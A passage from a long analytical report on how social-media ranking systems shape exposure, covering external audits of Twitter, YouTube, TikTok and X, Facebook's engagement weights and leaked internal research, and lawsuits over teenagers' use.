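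The time limits in *Digital Addiction* give some idea of how much presentation affects people's choices. Most phones and large platforms already offer similar tools, but few people use them, partly because they are hard to find in menus. When the researchers showed people the tool and guided them through it, 89 per cent set limits. Some may have done so only because of the guidance. But most kept their limits for weeks, which suggests that people did want to restrain their use, even though few used the existing tools.

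Regret is ambiguous evidence too. The participants in that study also said that they ate too much unhealthy food and exercised too little, and few people would conclude from this that restaurants serve customers without their consent. Someone who regrets an evening of scrolling may be forgetting how much they enjoyed it. People can also report regret in a survey without giving anything up, which is a weakness of ranking by stated preference as well. Paying for a time limit is better evidence, but so is the $55 that TikTok users wanted before they would give up the app on their own, which suggests that they value it. The same person may want to keep the app and use it for an hour less each day, but a choice between accepting the terms and having no account gives them no way to agree to that.

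## Audits and observation of deployed systems

Most of the experiments on time spent tested whole apps, so they provide little evidence about what the ranking showed people. Audits measure this directly by testing deployed systems from outside, using automated accounts, donated user data or platform data. They mostly measure exposure, meaning which posts or videos reach which accounts.

### Three designs and their errors

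Automated accounts, often called sock puppets, open a feed and follow a script, such as watching every fitness video and skipping everything else. Researchers can give two accounts identical histories, change one thing and attribute the difference between the feeds to that change. But people behave less consistently than a script. They get bored, have several interests at once and sometimes let a video play because they have put the phone down. Scripted behaviour gives the platform an unusually clear signal, so the feed may narrow faster than it would for a person. Platforms also try to block bots, and they may treat new accounts differently from old ones.

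Donated histories are records that real users give researchers of what they saw on a platform. They reflect real behaviour, but the volunteers differ from other users. The records also can't show whether the recommender pushed a topic or the person kept choosing it.

Platform data can cover millions of people and include comparisons that no outsider could set up. However, the company controls which data researchers get and which questions they can ask, and outsiders often can't check the results.

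### Political amplification on Twitter

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users on the ranked feed. The researchers were Twitter employees or paid consultants. Their measure was:

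amplification = (share of ranked users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1

A value of 0 per cent means that ranking made no difference to a group's reach, and 100 per cent means that ranking doubled it. A tweet counted as reaching someone once half of it had stayed on their screen for half a second.

From April to August 2020, the researchers tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. The gap was largest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167 per cent and the Liberals 43 per cent. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

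When the researchers looked at politicians individually, they found no link between party and amplification. This can be true alongside the result for parties because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians who each reach ten people on the chronological feed, with no overlap, and ranking doubles each politician's reach to 20. If the two left-wing politicians now reach the same 20 people, their party's reach is still 20. If the two right-wing politicians reach separate groups of 20, their party's reach doubles to 40.

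Ranking also slightly favoured news from right-leaning American outlets, though the pattern depended on which ratings the researchers used to classify outlets. They could not say why the right gained more, but noted that parties use Twitter differently. People on the chronological feed saw posts shared by users with ranked feeds, which probably made the measured differences too small.

Company control is less worrying when employees publish a result that is awkward for their employer. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis, and the platform has since changed its owner and its ranking. Gauthier and colleagues used a different method and found a modest tilt to the right on X in 2023, which makes the American result more credible.

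### The dispute over YouTube

People have argued over whether YouTube leads its viewers to extremes. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began suggesting white supremacist material. Later audits partly supported her concern, since bots that only followed recommendations received politically slanted ones.

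*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarises studies that used browsing data to follow real people's viewing for many months. On average, people did not watch more radical videos as time passed or as a session went on, and those who did watch radical videos tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2023 that viewing of extremist channels was concentrated among a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. Many of them subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites.

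Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Bots can be used to test whether YouTube recommends slanted videos, but not whether a person would have found worse ones without its recommendations. Browsing records show what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined bot audits with records of real viewing. From a panel of 87,988 Americans, they chose 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many with heavy far-right viewing. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three each followed one rule, choosing the top sidebar suggestion, a random sidebar suggestion or a random homepage video. The researchers subtracted the partisanship of the videos a rule-following bot watched from that of the videos the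 person watched, and treated the difference as the person's own preference.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the people watched. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In another experiment, when bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

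This is good evidence that YouTube does not, on its own, lead the typical viewer to extreme content. It is weaker evidence that the recommender plays no part in what extreme viewers watch. Suppose the homepage offers 15 videos, one of them far-right, and someone always picks that one. A bot that picks at random will choose it one time in 15, so the homepage will look moderate even though it supplied everything the person watched.

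The method also takes people's tastes as they were in 2021 or 2022, so it can't detect changes in taste that years of earlier recommendations had already caused. YouTube had also changed its ranking in 2019, so the early critics may have been right about the system they described.

### How quickly a TikTok feed narrows

The recommender's influence is easier to see on TikTok because users choose so little of what plays next. Kaplan and colleagues tested the mobile app with automated accounts. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues did the same on the website in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher operated three accounts by hand, and the team then built automated accounts from the viewing history of one of them. All the Amnesty accounts were registered as 13-year-olds, and the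 manual ones were based in France.

| Audit | Accounts | Interest shown | Viewing | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 90 automated, across three topics | Fitness | 25 videos from search, then 200 from the feed | 38% fitness, against 1.5% with no interest shown |
| Amnesty International, manual | 3 | Sadness and mental health | 15 to 20 minutes | Nearly all mental health, up to half of it sad or depressive |
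| Amnesty International, automated | 12 | Sadness | A history in which 7.6% of videos were sad | 16% sad or depressive |
| Pecher and colleagues | 8 automated | US politics, plus any cooking videos that appeared | 25 politics videos from search, then about an hour a day | 60–80% politics or cooking after the first day (cooking alone about 25%) |

The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). At that rate, the 200 videos in Kaplan and colleagues' test are a little over two days' viewing. Their fitness category included ordinary exercise videos as well as the dieting and body-shaming content that often appears alongside them, so the 38 per cent figure does not measure harmful content.

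Amnesty's manual accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. Two of the three received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did in less than three hours. The researcher rewatched videos about sadness or mental health and skipped everything else, more consistently than most teenagers would.

The automated accounts answer part of that objection because sad videos were only a small part of their histories. At 4.9 per cent of the history, sad videos made up almost 13 per cent of the next recommendations, and the share rose as the history contained more of them. The response to videos about self-harm was weaker. At most, sad and self-harm videos together made up 21.4 per cent of an automated feed, well below what the manual accounts received. Amnesty suggests that some of the original videos had disappeared and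 that a real phone may send TikTok more information. With so few accounts, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. (The European Commission has since made its own preliminary findings about TikTok's feed.)

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether users can reverse the narrowing. They copied an account's viewing history to several new accounts, then had each copy behave differently. In an initial test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for an account with no history. The button works, but users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it.

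The effect did not always last. After 200 videos, some accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again. The topic returned in all five cooking tests, four of five fitness tests and two of five sports betting tests. It returned less often after accounts had used "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, though an account that starts watching fitness videos again also gives TikTok a reason to show more of them. Someone trying to avoid the topic would presumably want one refusal to outweigh a few moments of renewed attention.

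Donated viewing histories show the same pattern in real users. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained 146 per cent more appearance-focused videos, 335 per cent more dieting videos and 4,343 per cent more videos promoting eating disorders (about 44 times as many). The healthy group must have seen very few videos of this last kind.

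*TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a later review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), adds that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. The researchers suspect that TikTok was responding to watch time rather than likes. This would help explain why people in recovery struggle to keep such videos out of their feeds even when they know how the ranking works. But the participants were volunteers, and the illness may have shaped the feed rather than the other way round.

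### Political feeds on TikTok

Feeds can also narrow more for one political side than for the other. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 usable tests in New York, Texas and Georgia. Partisan accounts first played up to 400 videos from one side, then spent six days playing whatever the For You feed served. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5 per cent more from the other side.

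Much of that was criticism of Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the project, reports that attacks on their own side made up 14.2 per cent of what Democratic accounts saw, compared with 5.8 per cent for Republican accounts. Differences in likes, shares and follower counts did not explain the skew. But the Republican training videos came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders, so the two sets were not equivalent. The team also lost 244 of its 567 attempted runs, some to TikTok's bot detection and some to broken internet connections.

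Pecher and colleagues found a different pattern in 2025 and 2026. Accounts interested in one side mostly got videos from that side, without any drift towards the other. Four accounts that watched both sides equally got mainly left-leaning videos. The researchers suspect that news events in the US contributed. Four accounts are also too few to overturn the earlier finding. Together, the two results suggest that a political tilt measured in one campaign is not a fixed property of the system.

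Engaging with political content did not always fill the feed with it. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts around the 2024 election. Even the accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of fewer than 0.3 news videos and 1.6 other political videos per session. This is hard to reconcile with Pecher and colleagues' feeds a year later, where political videos outnumbered even cooking videos, which made up about a quarter of the total. Pecher and colleagues' accounts sent very strong signals by watching, liking and bookmarking every matching video, which may explain some of the difference. The two studies may also define "political" differently.

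Some topics faded from feeds however strongly accounts signalled interest in them. Pecher and colleagues trained eight accounts on videos about climate change and eight on videos about vaccines, and all sixteen also watched any cooking videos that appeared. Over 15 days, the climate accounts received six climate videos between them and the vaccine accounts received 126 vaccine videos, while cooking videos came to dominate both sets of feeds. The politics accounts received 5,117 political videos. TikTok's system evidently doesn't amplify every divisive interest, though outsiders can't tell whether moderation, ranking or a shortage of videos caused the difference.

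### X's language model and access under the DSA

X added its language model, Grok, to its ranking and moderation code in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found no earlier scholarly analysis of that change. They examined the code itself, and a review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had done so. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they reached its source or something X had not released.

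They found 13 such gaps, including the ranking models, the production weights and the instructions given to Grok. Grok can attach 13 annotations to each post, and filters can remove posts it marks as spam, violence, gore or adult content. The code contains no definition of "spam" or "low quality", because those judgements happen inside the model. One annotation labels a post's politics as left, right or neutral. The released code does not use this label for ranking, but an optional setting can record how many posts of each kind a viewer receives.

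The Grok features are off by default in the released code, and the real settings are not public, so the audit shows only what the system could do to users' feeds. The audit covers the 2025 release, and X has since described a newer ranking model and published its weights, which may have closed some of the gaps. Measuring Grok's effect on exposure would require an audit of feeds from before and after the change.

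The DSA could give researchers some of the missing material. Article 40 gives them access to publicly accessible data and, if they are vetted and studying systemic risks, to non-public data. According to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), the access rule for public data has applied since 2023, but platforms have delayed or refused requests. The EU adopted the procedure for non-public data only in July 2025 and opened the application portal that October. None of the audits described here used non-public data obtained this way. Pecher and colleagues relied on Article 40 differently, arguing that it permitted them to run bots that broke TikTok's terms of service.

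Researchers also have to specify the data they need, which is difficult when they can't see what a company holds. Bekavac and Mayer's list of gaps could help because it includes specific items to request, such as Grok's instructions and the settings that turn each feature on.

### Effects on people who post

Ranking also affects the people who write the posts. In a 2021 paper, William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users whose expressions of outrage earned more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. Experiments with 240 people, in which the researchers controlled the feedback, supported this finding. People also copied the tone of their networks. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, feedback made less difference.

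Brady and colleagues did not vary the ranking, and people would also get likes on a chronological feed. But ranking affects how many people see a post and therefore how much feedback its author gets. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who see any post like it. If the system shows a calm post to 1,000 people and an angry one to 1,500, the author gets 20 likes for the calm post and 30 for the angry one. The author then has a reason to write more angry posts, even though readers are equally likely to like either kind.

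If enough authors respond this way, public discussion becomes angrier even if no reader changes their mind. Experiments on a few thousand readers' feeds miss network-wide effects like this one.

The evidence that anger earns more engagement is mixed. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) found that toxic and partisan videos attracted more engagement in a set of 51,680 political videos. Piccardi and colleagues, however, found that hostile political posts on X in 2024 got no more engagement than moderate ones. The incentive to post angry content probably varies by platform and period, and these studies do not trace all the steps from a change in ranking to a change in what people write.

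### From exposure to lasting effects

Audits can establish that a system showed one account more of something than another, and sometimes which behaviour caused the difference, but not whether the exposure had a lasting effect on the user. An automated account has no mood or opinions to change, and Twitter's measure of reach counts a post even if someone scrolled past it in a second. Donated histories come from real people, but a month of viewing records can't show what those people would have been like with a different feed.

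Research on eating disorders shows how hard it is to establish that exposure causes lasting harm. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain review experiments in which young women felt worse about their bodies immediately after watching dieting or pro-anorexia videos. A study that followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months found no effect of TikTok use on body image, but it was too small to rule one out. In another study, which followed 252 female students for nine weeks, those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive diets, which suggests that at least part of the influence runs from the person to the feed.

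## What company documents and trial evidence show

Internal documents can show what a company knew about its feed's effects, which alternatives it tested and why it rejected them. Outsiders who audit the feed can see only what it recommends. Many of the public documents come from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who disclosed more than 1,300 in 2021. Others come from lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, in which the plaintiffs obtained internal files and questioned employees under oath.

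Neither collection is a fair sample. Haugen chose what to disclose, and lawyers quote whatever helps their clients. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues explain in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* that the news site Gizmodo published Haugen's documents in batches, after outside experts helped review them, and held back some that needed closer checks. The documents are still good evidence of what a company measured, which trade-offs it saw and what it decided, but weaker evidence of how ranking affects users in general. Most of the internal studies were surveys or short tests, and an employee's alarmed message shows only what that employee thought.

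### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced a new aim for News Feed, its main ranked feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, described it as "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

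*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive, based on Haugen's documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, users were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

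Facebook gave each type of interaction a number of points and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different values for event replies. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was still worth nine points, as much as nine likes at full value. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words, so an insult could easily qualify.

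Staff chose these weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and found that respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare still earned 5 or 30 points. Staff also looked at experiments in which some people's posts had received extra likes or comments, and estimated how much more those people posted afterwards. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting rather than what they found meaningful.

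The change worked by Facebook's main measures. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz, citing a 2019 research note, reports that time spent looking at News Feed rose. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

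### Warnings that the change rewarded anger

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. One BuzzFeed list about white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in the matter because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic. But a Facebook researcher who checked the claim in November found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a provocative article could attract both. Other staff found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

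Political parties made the same complaint. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported on a trip to Europe, where several parties had told them that the change had made politics worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of it. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

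These reports are relevant to whether a change in ranking changes what people write, which audits have not traced. They also rely on the accounts of politicians, who might prefer to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. A Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021) includes a partial check by Dominik Batorski, whose company analyses social media. He found that negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and Facebook's researchers did not name the party that gave them the 80 per cent figure, so his analysis doesn't refute that figure.

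Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the US. Total shares of Republican posts reached double those of Democratic posts in the first half of 2019, although Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought Facebook's 2018 ranking change was a possible cause but could not establish it.

Facebook employees thought the new ranking weights rewarded angry posts and that publishers and political parties were adapting to them. The company's spokesman said a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", which had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the employees had made a narrower claim.

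### What Facebook changed afterwards

One proposed remedy concerned "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a part of the formula that raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed this boost from posts about politics and health, after the change reduced false content in early tests. In a planning document, staff proposed to remove it from all posts and check the effect on misinformation and on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" (a session is one visit to the app).

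According to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the proposal, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That condition was hard to meet because the metric consisted of comments, reshares and reactions, so a change meant to stop posts spreading through long chains of reshares would tend to lower it whether or not users were worse off.

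*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses company documents to trace the weight Facebook gave the angry emoji when ranking posts. From 2017, it and the other emoji reactions each counted for as much as five likes, though Facebook publicly said that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry emoji on posts they disliked, which would have brought them more such posts. Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

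In 2019, staff had proposed treating anger differently after finding that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality political news. The company rejected the idea at the last minute because it did not want to distinguish between emotions. Some employees also defended anger as a normal part of protest against corrupt governments. The eventual choice of zero was only partly scientific. Metz quotes a planning note from July 2020 in which staff consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

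Users clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. Even if "angry" and "love" had each counted for five likes, "angry" would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from those three buttons. It could matter much more for the posts that attracted it.

After Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity on the platform did not change. Facebook altered other weights at about the same time and stopped counting one-character comments, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the company made a change its staff had been requesting for more than a year, with no measurable loss.

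Weights could also make Facebook's own safety measures ineffective. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a handful scored as high as a billion. Facebook usually demoted a suspect post by halving its score, which would have left the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

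In another test, reducing harmful posts did lower engagement. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook's researchers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad, and ranked those posts lower.

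Users then saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. In a summary, staff wrote that the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and that this had led them to try demoting more posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

The episode is good evidence of how Facebook made such decisions. Facebook replaced a version that did more to reduce what users considered harmful with one that did less, and the team wrote in its summary that it made the second attempt because visits had fallen. A Facebook spokesman said that the company never changed News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to the newspaper had no say in such decisions. Both statements could be true even if the number of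 visits had a large influence on those decisions.

It is less clear whether the stronger version would have been better for users. People might open an app less because they are no longer drawn to posts they dislike, or because the app has removed something they enjoyed. Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell. Facebook's tests on borderline nudity and the angry reaction showed that such changes don't always reduce engagement. Engagement and users' judgement conflict over some posts, and a company has to run the test to find out which.

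### Project Mercury

Facebook also studied what happened when people stopped using its platforms. The main source is a brief by US school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google in federal court in Oakland, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). In late 2019, Facebook researchers designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen called Project Mercury. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them as usual.

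In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project on the grounds that negative media coverage had influenced the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether the whole effect could really be due to perception. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that unpublished results would make Meta look like a tobacco company if they leaked.

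Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who responded that the study had found only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" without it. He said the pilot was meant to test whether the study's design could overcome such expectations, and that it had not.

The objection is serious, because people can't quit Facebook without knowing it. But it applies to every deactivation study, including the much larger one that Meta ran with academics in 2020, which found a small improvement in the same direction. Expectations are a less likely explanation for that result, because the control group also left for a week. The study's publication in 2025 weakens the charge that Meta suppressed all research of this kind. The school districts' account of the pilot doesn't give the number of participants, their ages or the size of the effect. The pilot therefore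 adds little to what academics have since measured, but it matters as evidence of what Meta knew in 2020 and chose not to publish.

The districts also allege that Meta lied to Congress. In December 2020, the company told the Senate in written answers that it could not determine whether heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. As the districts describe it, the pilot was about people who quit Facebook, not teenage girls in particular, so it does not directly contradict that answer, though a candid reply would have mentioned it. In a related case, state attorneys general also accuse Meta of deceiving the public. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed but made no finding about the actual statements at issue because neither side had identified them.

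### Figures on habit and control

In October 2024, more than a dozen US attorneys general sued TikTok, and faulty redactions in Kentucky's complaint let reporters read internal company figures. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported that, by TikTok's own count, a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers calculated that this could take under 35 minutes.

That calculation assumes videos of eight seconds each, which is about as short as TikTok videos get. At the median user's rate of about 90 videos a day, watching 260 would take nearly three days. The lawyers also replaced "habit" with "addicted", which means something different. Still, the figure shows that TikTok had studied how much viewing it takes before people keep coming back.

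The complaint also described a test of TikTok's screen-time tool, which prompts teenagers after 60 minutes and lets them continue by entering a passcode. Average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, a drop of 1.4 per cent. In *Digital Addiction*, limits that adults set for themselves with the researchers' help reduced use by 16 per cent. One TikTok project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent, and the company measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage improved. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context. Missing context is more likely to affect the meaning of the manager's remark than the measured fall in use.

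Meta ran large surveys on what it called "problematic use". To count, people had to report two things "very often" or "all the time": a lack of control or guilt over their use of Facebook, and harm to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. The school districts' brief gives the results of two surveys:

| Survey | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users | 3.1% severe, 55% mild |
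| 2019, with revised questions | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% problematic |

Meta published the 3.1 per cent figure as an upper bound on problematic use in the US. According to the districts, it never disclosed the 55 per cent figure or the later survey. The estimate rose to 12.5 per cent within a year, but both the questions and the countries had changed, so the problem had not necessarily quadrupled. The estimate depended heavily on how researchers asked, which makes "upper bound" a poor description. In 2023, Meta surveyed 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries, and about 20 per cent reported difficulty controlling their use of Instagram. These answers don't show how much of that difficulty was due to ranking and how much to friends, messages and notifications.

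### Time spent as a company goal

The Oakland documents leave little doubt that Meta set out to increase engagement, including among teenagers. The plaintiffs questioned Adam Mosseri, now head of Instagram, about a message in which he had written that Zuckerberg was suggesting "teen time spent" as the top goal for 2017. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that teams earned bonuses for large increases in engagement. According to one internal document, the ranked feed increased daily time in the app by 40 per cent. The 2020 academic experiment implies a smaller difference in the same direction, of about a quarter.

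Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 in a Los Angeles trial in which a young woman accused Meta and YouTube of harming her as a child. Reuters reported that her lawyer showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg said that Meta had once had such goals but had since changed its approach. A company can drop its targets for time spent and still rank content by engagement. In a message the districts quote, one employee wrote that "we literally are optimizing teens feeds for engagement". An expert whom Meta had hired, and later withdrew, did not dispute that its ranking systems had engagement objectives.

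YouTube was open about having a similar goal. In *Measure What Matters* (2018), the investor John Doerr describes how the company set out in 2012 to reach a billion hours of viewing a day and did so in 2016. Google argues in response to the lawsuits that YouTube is a streaming service rather than a social network, and that people watch it mainly on televisions.

The companies also say, correctly, that time spent is not the same as harm. Hagey and Horwitz report that after Facebook's 2018 change, people spent less time on the platform while its content became angrier. The plaintiffs rely on other documents to connect engagement goals with harm. One employee concluded that optimising for sessions "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers", and according to an internal presentation, the prevalence of bullying, self-harm and violent content was more than twice as high for teenagers as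 the average. The higher prevalence alone does not show that ranking caused it, because teenagers also differ from adults in their friends and interests.

In early 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims before trial. The ruling means that a jury could reasonably side with the district, not that the judge accepted its reading of the documents.

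Meta calls the plaintiffs' selection "cherry-picked quotes" and points to research that led to protections such as Teen Accounts, which have built-in restrictions and parental controls. Internal research can serve users, as the change to the angry reaction shows. But Meta may also have been selective about what it studied. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that company lawyers reviewed work on sensitive subjects at every stage and barred some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. Meta has described similar allegations as a few examples "stitched together" to fit a false narrative. Savage (2025) denies this in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. If Sattizahn is right, even full disclosure of Meta's files would leave gaps, because the company avoided collecting some of the evidence.

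## When platforms changed their ranking, and what made them

Facebook's leaked files give some support to the claim, often made by critics, that platforms change their ranking only when outsiders force them to. Staff proposals to make the feed less angry could wait more than a year for approval. But leaked files and court exhibits are a poor source of evidence about changes a company made willingly. It is fairer to examine the best-known changes and check what came just before each one, whether it reduced engagement and whether it lasted.

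| Date | Change | What came before it | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | YouTube ranks by watch time instead of clicks | An internal decision | Yes, with survey answers added later |
| January 2018 | Facebook favours interactions between people | Falling activity, and criticism after the 2016 election | Partly, since the weights kept changing |
| January 2019 | YouTube recommends fewer borderline videos | A year of press criticism | Yes, still in place in 2021 |
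| November 2020 | Facebook's emergency election measures | Fear of unrest | Mostly gone within months |
| August 2023 | Feeds without profiling in the EU | The DSA | Yes, in the EU |
| April 2024 | TikTok Lite suspends its rewards in the EU | A European Commission investigation | Yes, legally binding since August 2024 |
| October 2025 | A Dutch court orders Meta to remember users' choice of feed | A lawsuit by a digital rights group | Meta said it would appeal |
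| August 2026 | Meta accepts limits on American teenagers' use | Lawsuits by the states | Binding for five to ten years |

### From press criticism to legal orders

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming the earth is flat. Journalists and a former YouTube engineer, Guillaume Chaslot, had criticised its recommendations over the previous year. By December, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70 per cent less time watching recommended videos of these kinds from channels they did not subscribe to.

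Marc Faddoul, Chaslot and Hany Farid checked YouTube's figure in 2020 by collecting the suggestions shown next to videos from more than a thousand popular channels. Conspiracy videos had become about 40 per cent less common among the suggestions, after a larger drop in spring 2019 and a partial recovery. YouTube had measured viewing rather than suggestions, so both figures could be right.

Facebook took its emergency measures of 2020 because of events it feared, without being ordered to. In the days after the US election, it gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, and mainstream outlets became more prominent. Some employees asked to keep the change. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of such measures, told reporters that the company had never planned to make it permanent. Facebook lifted many of the measures in the following weeks and brought some back on 6 January 2021,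 when rioters stormed the US Capitol. It later kept a few, including a rule against recommending political groups.

Outside pressure can also push a platform to undo a ranking change. In February 2021, Facebook began to show people less political content, saying that users wanted less of it. In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would bring this content back. Meta said that users wanted more politics again, which may be true, but Trump and his allies had also accused the company for years of suppressing conservative views.

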